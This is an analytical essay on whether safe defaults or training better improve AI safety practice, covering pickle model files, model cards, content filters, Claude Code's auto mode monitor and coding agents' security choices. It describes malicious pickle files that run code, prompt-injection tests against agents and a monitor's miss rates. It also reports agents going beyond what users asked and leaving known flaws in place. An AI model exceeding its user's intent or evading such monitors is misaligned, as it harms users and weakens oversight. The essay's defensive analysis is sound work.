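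A trained model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called weights. To share a model, a developer saves its weights to a file and uploads the file to a site such as Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Most of these developers work in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving almost anything.

A pickle file is really a small program. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how Python follows its instructions to rebuild whatever the developer saved:

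1. The file gives the name of a function, and Python imports it.
2. The file supplies some values, and Python runs the function on them.
3. Python adds the result to the model it is rebuilding and goes on to the next instruction.

A pickle file can specify almost any Python function to run as the file loads. In a harmless file, the function might turn stored data into a table of weights. A malicious file can specify one that runs commands on the computer, which can steal login details before the developer has used the model. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face built to do this.

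Security specialists have publicised the danger since 2011. But the warning is hard to act on, because developers can't easily tell what a file will do before they load it, and they may need that particular model for their work.

In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format that can hold only numbers and a short description of them, so the file contains nothing to run. That November, PyTorch, the main library for building models, added a safer way to load pickle files, which lets a file call only a short list of functions needed to rebuild the weights. Developers had to opt in to each of these options. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) attributes the low uptake of such loading options to worries about compatibility.

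### PyTorch changes its loading default

PyTorch's developers began warning users in version 2.4 that safe loading would become the default. When they made the change, they cited a recent attack by a ByteDance intern to show the danger, according to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*. The new default reached ordinary users in version 2.6, released in 2025. The developers called it an important security improvement and acknowledged that it would break some existing programs.

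A developer who upgraded was now protected without having to know what pickle was, as long as her models needed only the permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (project folders on Hugging Face) that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the safe loader blocks. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a single month.

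The exceptions weaken the default in ways individual developers may not notice. The safe loader rejects models made with Flair, a library for analysing text, so Flair's maintainers wrote their own loading function that switches the protection off. Anyone who follows the instructions for one Flair model, which has over a million downloads, loads it without the protection. Hugging Face scans the file and warns of suspicious contents, but the model is harmless. Kellas and colleagues established this by inspecting the model's operations and reading Flair's source code, which few users would have time to do. Users are left to decide whether to trust the file, as they are when a mail program puts a warning banner on a genuine email.

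People are more likely to keep a safe default if it rarely gets in their way. Kellas and colleagues therefore built PickleBall, which uses each library's source code to work out what its harmless models need and permits only that. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's loader accepted fewer harmless models, but rejecting a fifth of them still gives people many reasons to turn PickleBall off.

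In March 2026, PyTorch 2.11 changed another default. PyTorch now asks for confirmation before downloading and running code from an untrusted repository, whereas earlier versions could do so with only a warning. This protection is weaker than safe loading, because the developer still has to judge whether the code is safe.

### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model in March 2025. Downloads of pickle models were still growing. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in only 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%).

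The 45% and 9% figures, from about a year apart, are not directly comparable. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, however old, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Newer models probably use pickle less, but the size of the change is unknown.

It is also unclear whether PyTorch's new default had much to do with this. The default governs how people load files, so a developer can keep saving models as pickle without ever encountering it. Developers might switch to safetensors because it is safer or because it loads faster, or the software they use to save models might pick the format for them. Neither count distinguishes between these explanations.

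These studies also didn't measure how many developers now load models with the protection on, or how many computers malicious models infected before and after the change. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that pickle was still widely used after safe options had been available for more than two years.

### A conversion that needed one click

Hugging Face also tried to make the switch to safetensors easy. It built a tool that converts a PyTorch model and sends the new file to the model's owner, who only has to accept it. Anyone can request a conversion for any public model.

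*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined how owners responded to these offers up to August 2024. They had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% unanswered. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Of the conversions that Hugging Face's own staff requested, 93% went through.

The same researchers followed 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and whose owners were still updating them in 2024. Of the 418 updates that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from the conversion tool, so very few owners converted a model without it.

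The tool therefore accounts for nearly all the switching among these older models, so doing the work for owners helped. But most owners who received an offer ignored it, which left the old format in place. Far more models would have a safe version by now if the conversion had gone ahead whenever an owner didn't reply.

However, there are good reasons not to treat silence as consent. Casey and colleagues read the 27 offers that had led to real discussion and found that owners wanted to check the converted file before accepting it. Some reported that converted files wouldn't load or that models performed worse after conversion. Many other offers probably went to people who had abandoned their projects. Automatic conversion would have protected more users but broken some working models, and the study can't show how many.

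Accepting the new file also didn't remove the danger, because 98.7% of the repositories that adopted safetensors kept the old file too. Repositories offering both formats accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month in the data from Kellas and colleagues. Whether those users are safe depends on which file their software opens.

### Model cards

A model card is a document that describes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it may fail. A site can provide a template with headings, but no tool can complete the card by default, because the developer has to supply the information.

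Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 42.8% had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. On average, a model with a card had about 13 times as many downloads as one without:

(90.5% / 32,111 models) / (9.5% / 42,859 models) ≈ 12.7

Most users download a model that has some documentation, which is reassuring. Well-known organisations may be more likely both to write model cards and to make popular models, so the link between cards and downloads doesn't show that writing a card attracts users. The most downloaded models also had longer cards, but many sections were empty across the whole set.

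A newer and much smaller count gives a better idea of what developers leave out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face:

| Subject | Share of cards that mention it |
|---|---|
| Model architecture, evaluation metrics, computing requirements | Over 90% each |
| Uses the model isn't suitable for | About 60% |
| Interpretability (how to understand the model's outputs) | About 20% |

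With only 100 cards, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the sample was random. The gap between 90% and 20% is still too large for sampling error to explain. The paper also lists unsuitable uses among the subjects that fewer than half of the cards covered, which doesn't match its 60% figure.

Developers seem to write down what they already know. They have to choose an architecture to train a model, and good test scores help advertise it. Working out where a model shouldn't be used takes extra thought, and the answer may discourage potential users. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

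Both studies measured whether text was present, not whether it was accurate or whether anyone read it. Neither compared developers who had a template with developers who didn't, so we can't tell how much the headings helped. A stricter template could raise the completion rate without improving safety, because a developer can fill in a section on limitations without testing for any.

### Content filters in model services

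Many practitioners send text to a provider's model over the internet and build the reply into their own product, without ever handling a model file. Model developers train these models to refuse some harmful requests, and a content filter separately checks the user's text, the model's reply or both. The filter blocks the request if the text exceeds a set threshold for harm.

The big providers have chosen quite different defaults:

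| Service | If the developer changes nothing | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, from Microsoft | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm are on, at medium severity. Detection of prompts that try to defeat the model's safeguards is also on | All of the default filters |
| Gemini API, from Google | Adjustable filters are off for Gemini 2.5 and later. Protection against the worst harms is on | The adjustable filters, but not the protection against the worst harms |
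| OpenAI API | OpenAI runs its own safety checks. Its free moderation service does nothing until the developer adds it | Whether to use the moderation service |
| Amazon Bedrock, from AWS | Bedrock's configurable guardrails do nothing until the customer sets one up | Which content to block, and which requests to check |

At Microsoft, developers get content filtering even if they never think about it. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* directed government customers who wanted modified filtering to an application form. This requirement falls somewhere between a default and a rule, because the customer can opt out but has to ask.

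A filter that is switched on may still work poorly for a particular product. Microsoft specifically trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages, including English, German and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells developers to do their own testing. A developer building a service for Turkish speakers therefore has less reason to rely on the same default filters.

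OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the moderation service and notes that it is free, but developers still have to know about the service and write the code that uses it. AWS customers likewise have to create a guardrail, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to name it in a request.

Since April 2026, an administrator has been able to apply one guardrail to every use of a Bedrock model across an organisation's accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). The guardrail works like a company-wide mail filter, and individual teams can add stricter rules.

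### Google switches its adjustable filters off

Google has loosened its default safety settings over time. In documentation from 2025, it listed "Block some" as the usual default for older models and "Block none" for newer stable ones. Google's *Safety settings* now lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and later.

Google's reason is that the models are safe enough for most uses without the extra filters. This is defensible, because filters block some legitimate text, such as violent dialogue in a video game, and add little protection when a model reliably refuses harmful requests. Google also keeps a layer of protection that nobody can disable. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes this layer as covering harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

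But the argument depends on how often the newer models produce harmful text with the filters off, and Google's instructions to developers don't include that rate. A developer whose users are children may also need more protection than the default provides, and will get it only if she finds the setting.

The providers don't report in their documentation how many developers change these settings. The evidence on MFA suggests that most will keep the default, which would leave filters on for most of Microsoft's customers and off for most of Google's. This is a guess, because configuring filters is a different kind of decision from turning on MFA. Google could easily check it by comparing filter use on its older and newer models, which had different defaults. If most developers accept the default, filter use should have dropped sharply with the newer models, whereas if they choose filters according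 to what their products need, similar products should have similar settings on both generations.

### Asking a developer to approve every command

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It can delete files or publish private code, so its maker has to decide which actions need permission. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the developer to approve almost every command and every change to a file.

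Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, an attentive developer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users pay attention when there is something substantial to read, though they may just disagree with plans more often.

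An experiment provides much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the permission requests displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions:

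| | Commands blocked | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either or both | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that the testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode plus a developer reviewing every command would have done barely better than auto mode alone.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more requests compared with about 17% early on. Completion of phishing lessons didn't decline in this way, but most employees didn't finish even their first one.

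The experiment probably understates how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and somebody protecting her company's database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Even if developers caught such commands at three times the rate on real projects, they would still miss most of them.

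### When developers switch the protection off

Claude Code's default of asking about everything is cautious, but many users found ways to be asked less. By Anthropic's count in mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed altogether.

This complicates the comparison with MFA. Most organisations kept Microsoft's security defaults, perhaps because an occasional phone prompt is tolerable. A coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times a day, so a developer gains much more by turning the requests off. A less strict default would be safer if the strictest one leads developers to run a quarter of sessions with no checks.

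One alternative is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where a mistaken command has nothing important to damage. Like a mail filter, a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Its comparison with the other approaches is qualitative, so it doesn't show how many accidents sandboxes prevent or how many developers would tolerate them.

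Auto mode is a compromise that lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without review. A second model checks other actions, such as running commands or sending data elsewhere, against what the developer asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't influence it. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the developer has to decide how to proceed.

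### How well the automatic check works

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous:

- Asking about each one: 10,000 interruptions, and 10 × 0.864 ≈ 9 dangerous actions go ahead.
- Auto mode, with the experiment's 89%: 10 × 0.11 ≈ 1 goes ahead.
- Auto mode, with the result below for real mistakes: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 2 go ahead.

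In both auto mode cases, the check would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, based on a 0.4% error rate on 10,000 real actions by agents Anthropic's employees were using.

The 17% is the share that the check missed among 52 real incidents in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It is higher than the 11% missed in the experiment, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some work, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the shared copy.

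In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully. Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is a relative reduction of 62%, but users chose which mode to use. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it allowed just as much harm.

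In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in web pages and other material that an agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with no check and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, a reduction of 69%. The automatic check stopped more attacks when the model was easier to fool. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its review.

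### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as an option. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans and stopped charging those users for the extra computing it needs. Developers who had already chosen another setting kept it, although some saw a message inviting them to switch. Customers on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, so that their administrators had time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

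Anthropic published the August figures a week before the default changed, so they don't cover how many users kept auto mode or whether accidents fell afterwards. The most revealing number would be the share of sessions that start with all checks bypassed. If it falls well below 25%, the new default will have protected people who had been bypassing checks to avoid the stricter one. If it stays the same, auto mode will mainly have replaced manual approval, which caught little.

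All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result because customers can get more work out of an agent that runs without interruption. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have adopted it first. The experiment is still convincing because its main result is so large that it would hold even with considerable bias. Another laboratory could also repeat the experiment with its own agent.

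### The EU's AI literacy duty

The European Union has also tried education. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. It originally required both to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and understand its risks. In 2025 guidance, the European Commission warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

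*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the duty in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must still consider what those people already know and how they will use the systems. But under the amended article, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

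Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and they had evidence that it burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission and national governments must now help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the amendment took effect on 27 July, before national authorities gained the power to enforce Article 4 on 2 August.

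The original wording at least specified a result, although one that would have been hard to check, while the new wording concerns effort. A company can probably cite a suitable course as evidence that it supports AI literacy, much as UC San Diego Health can cite completion records for its annual security training. Neither version requires a company to find out whether its staff act differently after training.

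### Does training change what AI practitioners do?

The experiments on password storage and the ACM's code of ethics give some reason to doubt the value of training, but they are a poor guide to how well a serious course would work, such as one on testing a medical model for bias. The four cases above don't show this either, because none of them compared practitioners who had taken a course with those who hadn't.

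Comparing training with defaults would be fairly easy, because much of what practitioners do leaves a public record. A company with 200 AI teams could randomly assign 100 to take a course this spring and the rest to take it in the autumn. Over the summer, it could count how many teams in each group release models in a safe format, describe unsuitable uses in their model cards and keep their content filters on. It could also change a default for half the teams in each group, to measure the effects of training and defaults on the same scale.

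Regulation 2026/1744 relaxed the duty to train employees, but it took a technical approach to non-consensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. It bans the sale of AI systems intended to produce either. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, unless the provider has put reasonable safeguards in place. These could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, and employee training would not be an adequate substitute.

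## Which AI safety practices can be built into defaults

The case for applying the lesson of phishing to AI rests on three premises:

1. AI practitioners have little attention to spare.
2. Protective steps, such as testing a model for harmful behaviour, are secondary to the work they are trying to finish.
3. A default takes effect without anyone's attention.

If all three are true, practitioners will probably adopt the protective steps that their tools take by default and skip most of the others, even those they were taught.

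### How well the premises hold for AI

Experienced engineers can forget about security while they work, much as the students in Bonn did. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and observed them programming with an AI assistant. The interview was a strong reminder, but none of those observed mentioned security in their first request to the assistant within the same hour, including some who had just described the relevant dangers. The study was small and no real users were at risk.

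Companies also tend to give other protective work a lower priority than building and releasing products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on "responsible AI" (RAI), a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that this often happens. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people whose work is underfunded have a reason to complain. But *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same thing by observing meetings at one technology organisation. A data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template, and another team filled in its risk templates afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied.

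The comparison with phishing is weaker here because AI practitioners, unlike many employees who click on phishing links, often lack the knowledge they need, according to Deng and colleagues, including those whose job is to test models for fairness. In one study, many of them ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. Training therefore has more room to help than with phishing, and a default test is of little use to a team that can't interpret it.

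Practitioners also adopt protective practices for reasons other than defaults. Studies since 2023 report much wider use of fairness toolkits and documentation, partly because of company policies and regulation. One developer told Nahar and colleagues that she would use the risk templates only if she had to. When a tool can take a protective step by itself, a default will probably lead to wider adoption than a course will. For other steps, employers' demands may matter more than defaults or courses.

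### Sorting the practices

| Practice | What a tool can do unasked | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Loading model files safely | Refuse files that could run hidden code | Deciding whether to trust a file it refuses |
| Logging | Record each request and action | Reading the logs, and deciding how long to keep private data |
| Running a standard evaluation | Test every version before release and save the results | Working out what the results mean for this product |
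| Documenting a model | Fill in the architecture and test scores | Explaining where nobody should use the model |
| Choosing a threat model (who might attack or misuse the system, and how) | Suggest common threats | Deciding which of them matter |
| Deciding not to deploy | Block a release that scores below a threshold | Setting the threshold, and accepting the delay |

A default works well when someone knows a good setting that suits most users. Safe file loading meets this condition because almost no one wants a model file that can steal passwords. A standard evaluation only partly meets it, because a hospital's triage model and a chatbot for teenagers can fail in different ways. More than 100 of the studies in the review found that the available guidelines and tools were too general for practitioners' work.

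Fairness testing shows why a good setting may not exist. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 800 in the first group would repay but only 500 in the second. A model that approves exactly the people who would repay gets these results:

- Share of all applicants approved: 80% and 50%, so it fails a test that requires equal approval rates.
- Share of future repayers approved: 100% and 100%, so it passes a test of equal opportunity.

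A library that runs only one of these tests by default builds in one disputed definition of fairness. It could run both, but then someone at the bank has to decide whether a failed test matters.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) formalizes the same condition. Imposing the best single option on everyone gives ideal results if they all have the same preferences, but worse results once the best option differs enough between people. Free choice can then do better or worse. If people's choices are unrelated to their needs, the best single option does at least as well. Unlike a mandate, a default lets people with unusual needs opt out, but they have to notice that it doesn't suit them.

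Suppose 20 of 100 AI teams would choose and run a suitable evaluation on their own. A default evaluation that suits 90 teams would be a big improvement. One that suits only 30 may still raise the number of teams that run a suitable test, but up to 70 teams could get a pass that means very little. If that pass reassures them, as the phishing lesson page reassured some employees, they might be worse off than with no test.

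Education can help more with the steps that a tool can't take. Nahar and colleagues had an AI system write short, surprising stories about harm a practitioner's own product might cause. In one, software that schedules repairs neglects the only lift a disabled employee can use, because few people ride it. In a study with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in the subject, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This is encouraging because imagining what could go wrong is the main part of choosing a threat model. But the study measured engagement with an exercise, so it doesn't show whether anyone later built a safer product.

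### Safeguards that users remove

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, which may remove the safeguards its developer built in. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, warns that hobbyists who build on these models may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to maintain the safeguards.

Defaults are a poor defence against someone who wants to make harmful material, because he will switch them off, and a course won't stop him either. Defaults can still help a hobbyist who retrains a model to draw in a particular style and doesn't realise that she has weakened its safeguards. Her training software could rerun the original safety tests each time she finishes and show her what has changed.

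*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* finds that unsafe ways of loading models remain widespread despite Hugging Face's scans and warnings, and concludes that technical defences alone don't change what developers do. But developers can ignore the warnings and don't have to use the safer format, so the findings are better evidence against optional safeguards than against defaults.

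### Standard tests as boxes to tick

If every team runs the same test, managers may start to treat a pass as proof of safety, and developers may tune their models to pass it. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies worried that their work was already turning into box-ticking. Tools such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can't guarantee that a large language model is safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that claims of safety became acceptable because of the practices that grew up around these tools.

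This is a serious problem, but compulsory courses have it too. An automatic test at least produces results that an outsider can check. Its maintainers can also change the questions regularly and require a written response to each failure, though a hurried team may write "accepted" every time.

### One wrong setting, copied everywhere

If 1,000 teams each choose a setting and each has a 10% chance of choosing badly, about 100 will get it wrong. If one company chooses for all of them with the same chance of error, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is wrong and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The single choice is more dangerous if an attacker can exploit the same mistake everywhere at once.

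A small example is FastAPI, a Python framework for building web services. By default, it publishes a list of all the requests an application accepts, which is convenient during development but useful to an attacker later. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build applications with FastAPI and prepare them for real users. Both agents left the list public.

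A company with a good security team should make fewer mistakes than the average user, and it can correct a bad default for everyone who installs the next update. It can also try a new default on a small share of users first. These are good reasons to accept some risk of an error that affects all users at once, but they apply less to an evaluation that misses a danger nobody has thought of, because nothing visibly breaks.

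### Who chooses, who pays and who needs to know

Default settings give a few companies a lot of influence over everyone else's safety, and the people who work at them may not share the public's priorities. In one survey that Deng and colleagues describe, the public put more weight on safety and privacy than AI practitioners did. The companies also pay for the defaults. For example, Anthropic pays for the extra computing that auto mode uses, and a company whose strict settings break customers' products may lose them to a competitor.

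A company that leaves a protection off has also chosen a default. Regulators could require large providers to publish their default settings, the reasons for them, and the share of customers who change them. The requirement would cost little and would let outsiders notice when a provider quietly loosened a setting.

Education still has to come first, because somebody has to design the defaults, but this is a reason to teach a few people a great deal, as Google does with the experts who build its safe libraries. Those people also need to understand how others will use the product. An engineer who knows how to test a chatbot may not know which mistakes would be dangerous in a hospital.

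### When coding agents choose the tools

AI agents now write much of the code and often choose which libraries to use. If a practitioner asks an agent to build an AI product and doesn't mention safety, the agent's defaults may determine whether the product has any logging or evaluation.

Framework defaults seem to help coding agents much as they help people. In 12 test sessions, Ong and Vikati asked agents for features such as logins and file uploads but left most security choices open. Applications built with FastAPI passed 92% to 96% of the tests of stated requirements, while those built with Next.js, which supplies fewer of the relevant protections, averaged 73% to 75%. About half of the gap came from six tests that FastAPI's built-in features handle automatically. No session produced a limit on repeated login attempts, and nobody had asked for one. The sample is small, but results differed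 much less between the two agents than between the two frameworks.

Agents that choose a library version from memory also often choose an outdated one. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents on 60 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version of the relevant package in 29% of usable runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both agents always chose outdated versions for GitHub Actions, where they typed the version from memory, but never for packages from the main Python and JavaScript registries, where the usual installation commands fetch the latest version by default.

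The researchers then added an automatic check that blocks outdated versions and names the current one. It fixed 93% of Opus's outdated choices and 96% of DeepSeek's. In two of the remaining cases, DeepSeek rejected the correction as a possible attack.

Outdated versions may contain known vulnerabilities. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to the packages that software projects rely on. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The agents may have had different tasks, so this doesn't show that they were worse at the same job. But when agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was already available 87% of the time.

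Even "always use the latest version" is an imperfect default. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 83 million downloads a week, and published two malicious versions. Strictly following this default could have led agents to install them. Waiting a few days before accepting a new version would reduce this risk but also delay urgent security fixes.

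AI agents may respond better to security instructions than people do to security training. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two agents build 100 applications each, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and once without. The paragraph reduced the number of problems that scanners reported by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages, partly because its mention of passwords and sessions led the agents to add login systems to applications that had no user accounts. The paragraph didn't suit every project, which is the usual problem with defaults.

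*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) reports only modest gains from a security prompt when AI assistants built login systems. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that agents wrote more secure code on two benchmarks when given the requirements that applied to the task. Tailoring the instructions may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different tasks and tests.

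Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, recreated the situations in which agents had introduced 70 real vulnerabilities. With an ordinary prompt, agents reintroduced the same kind of vulnerability in 25.7% of runs. Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and giving it a reusable set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. A detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details too literally. Across all the prompts and models they tried, the agent had recognised the danger in about a fifth of the failed runs but left the flaw in.

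A short instruction can help a lot, but the engineers Bappy and colleagues observed didn't think to give one. The tool should therefore include suitable instructions by default and check the result, because agents don't always follow instructions.

It is less clear whether agents will push everyone towards the same few libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found similar preferences in all the models it covered, probably because they learned from similar code. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) found that two agents had the same first choice in 7 of 12 categories, but in 6 of those 7 that choice was to write their own code. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes agents proposed to software projects and found a diverse range of libraries. Only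 1.3% of the proposals added a new library. Agents working on existing projects mostly use the libraries already there, so any narrowing would probably appear first in new projects.

None of these studies tested whether agents building AI products add safety evaluations without being asked. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) is a published plan for a related experiment. The experiment will vary the instructions and permissions that two agents receive, then record which libraries the agents choose and whether they tell the user. Researchers could add an evaluation library to a design like this fairly easily.

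### An experiment with an evaluation library

Only two of the 161 studies in the review of responsible AI were controlled experiments. The maintainers of a popular evaluation library could run a better test of defaults against teaching by recruiting projects that agree to share data and randomly assigning them to four groups:

- The library runs a standard safety check before every release, and the team can switch it off with one line of code.
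- The check is available but off, and the team gets a half-hour tutorial on how to use it and interpret the results.
- The team gets both the automatic check and the tutorial.
- The team gets neither, though it can still find the check in the documentation.

All of an organisation's projects should go into the same group, so that colleagues don't pass the tutorial on to teams that weren't supposed to get it. After six months, the researchers would count how many projects in each group still run the check and how many defects their teams have found and fixed. They should include every project they assigned, even if the team ignored the tutorial or switched the check off.

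A team that tests more will find more defects, even if its model is no worse. So as well as counting the defects that teams find, the researchers should test every project's latest release themselves, using questions the teams haven't seen, and count the serious defects that remain.

Suppose 20% of projects would run the check with no encouragement, and the tutorial raises this to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about:

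7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² ≈ 290 projects

That makes nearly 1,200 projects in all, or somewhat more if many come from the same organisations. The same number would be enough to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of releases with a serious defect. That is a lot for one library, but the experiment could span several libraries.

If attention is the main constraint, the automatic check should greatly increase testing and the tutorial should barely change it. If teams that get both produce releases with far fewer defects than teams that get only the check, then practitioners need teaching to use the check's results.

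The researchers should also record whether a person or an agent set up each project. A developer who leaves the setup to an agent may never apply what she learned from the tutorial, so in a later round the library could put the same advice in the instructions the agent reads before starting work.
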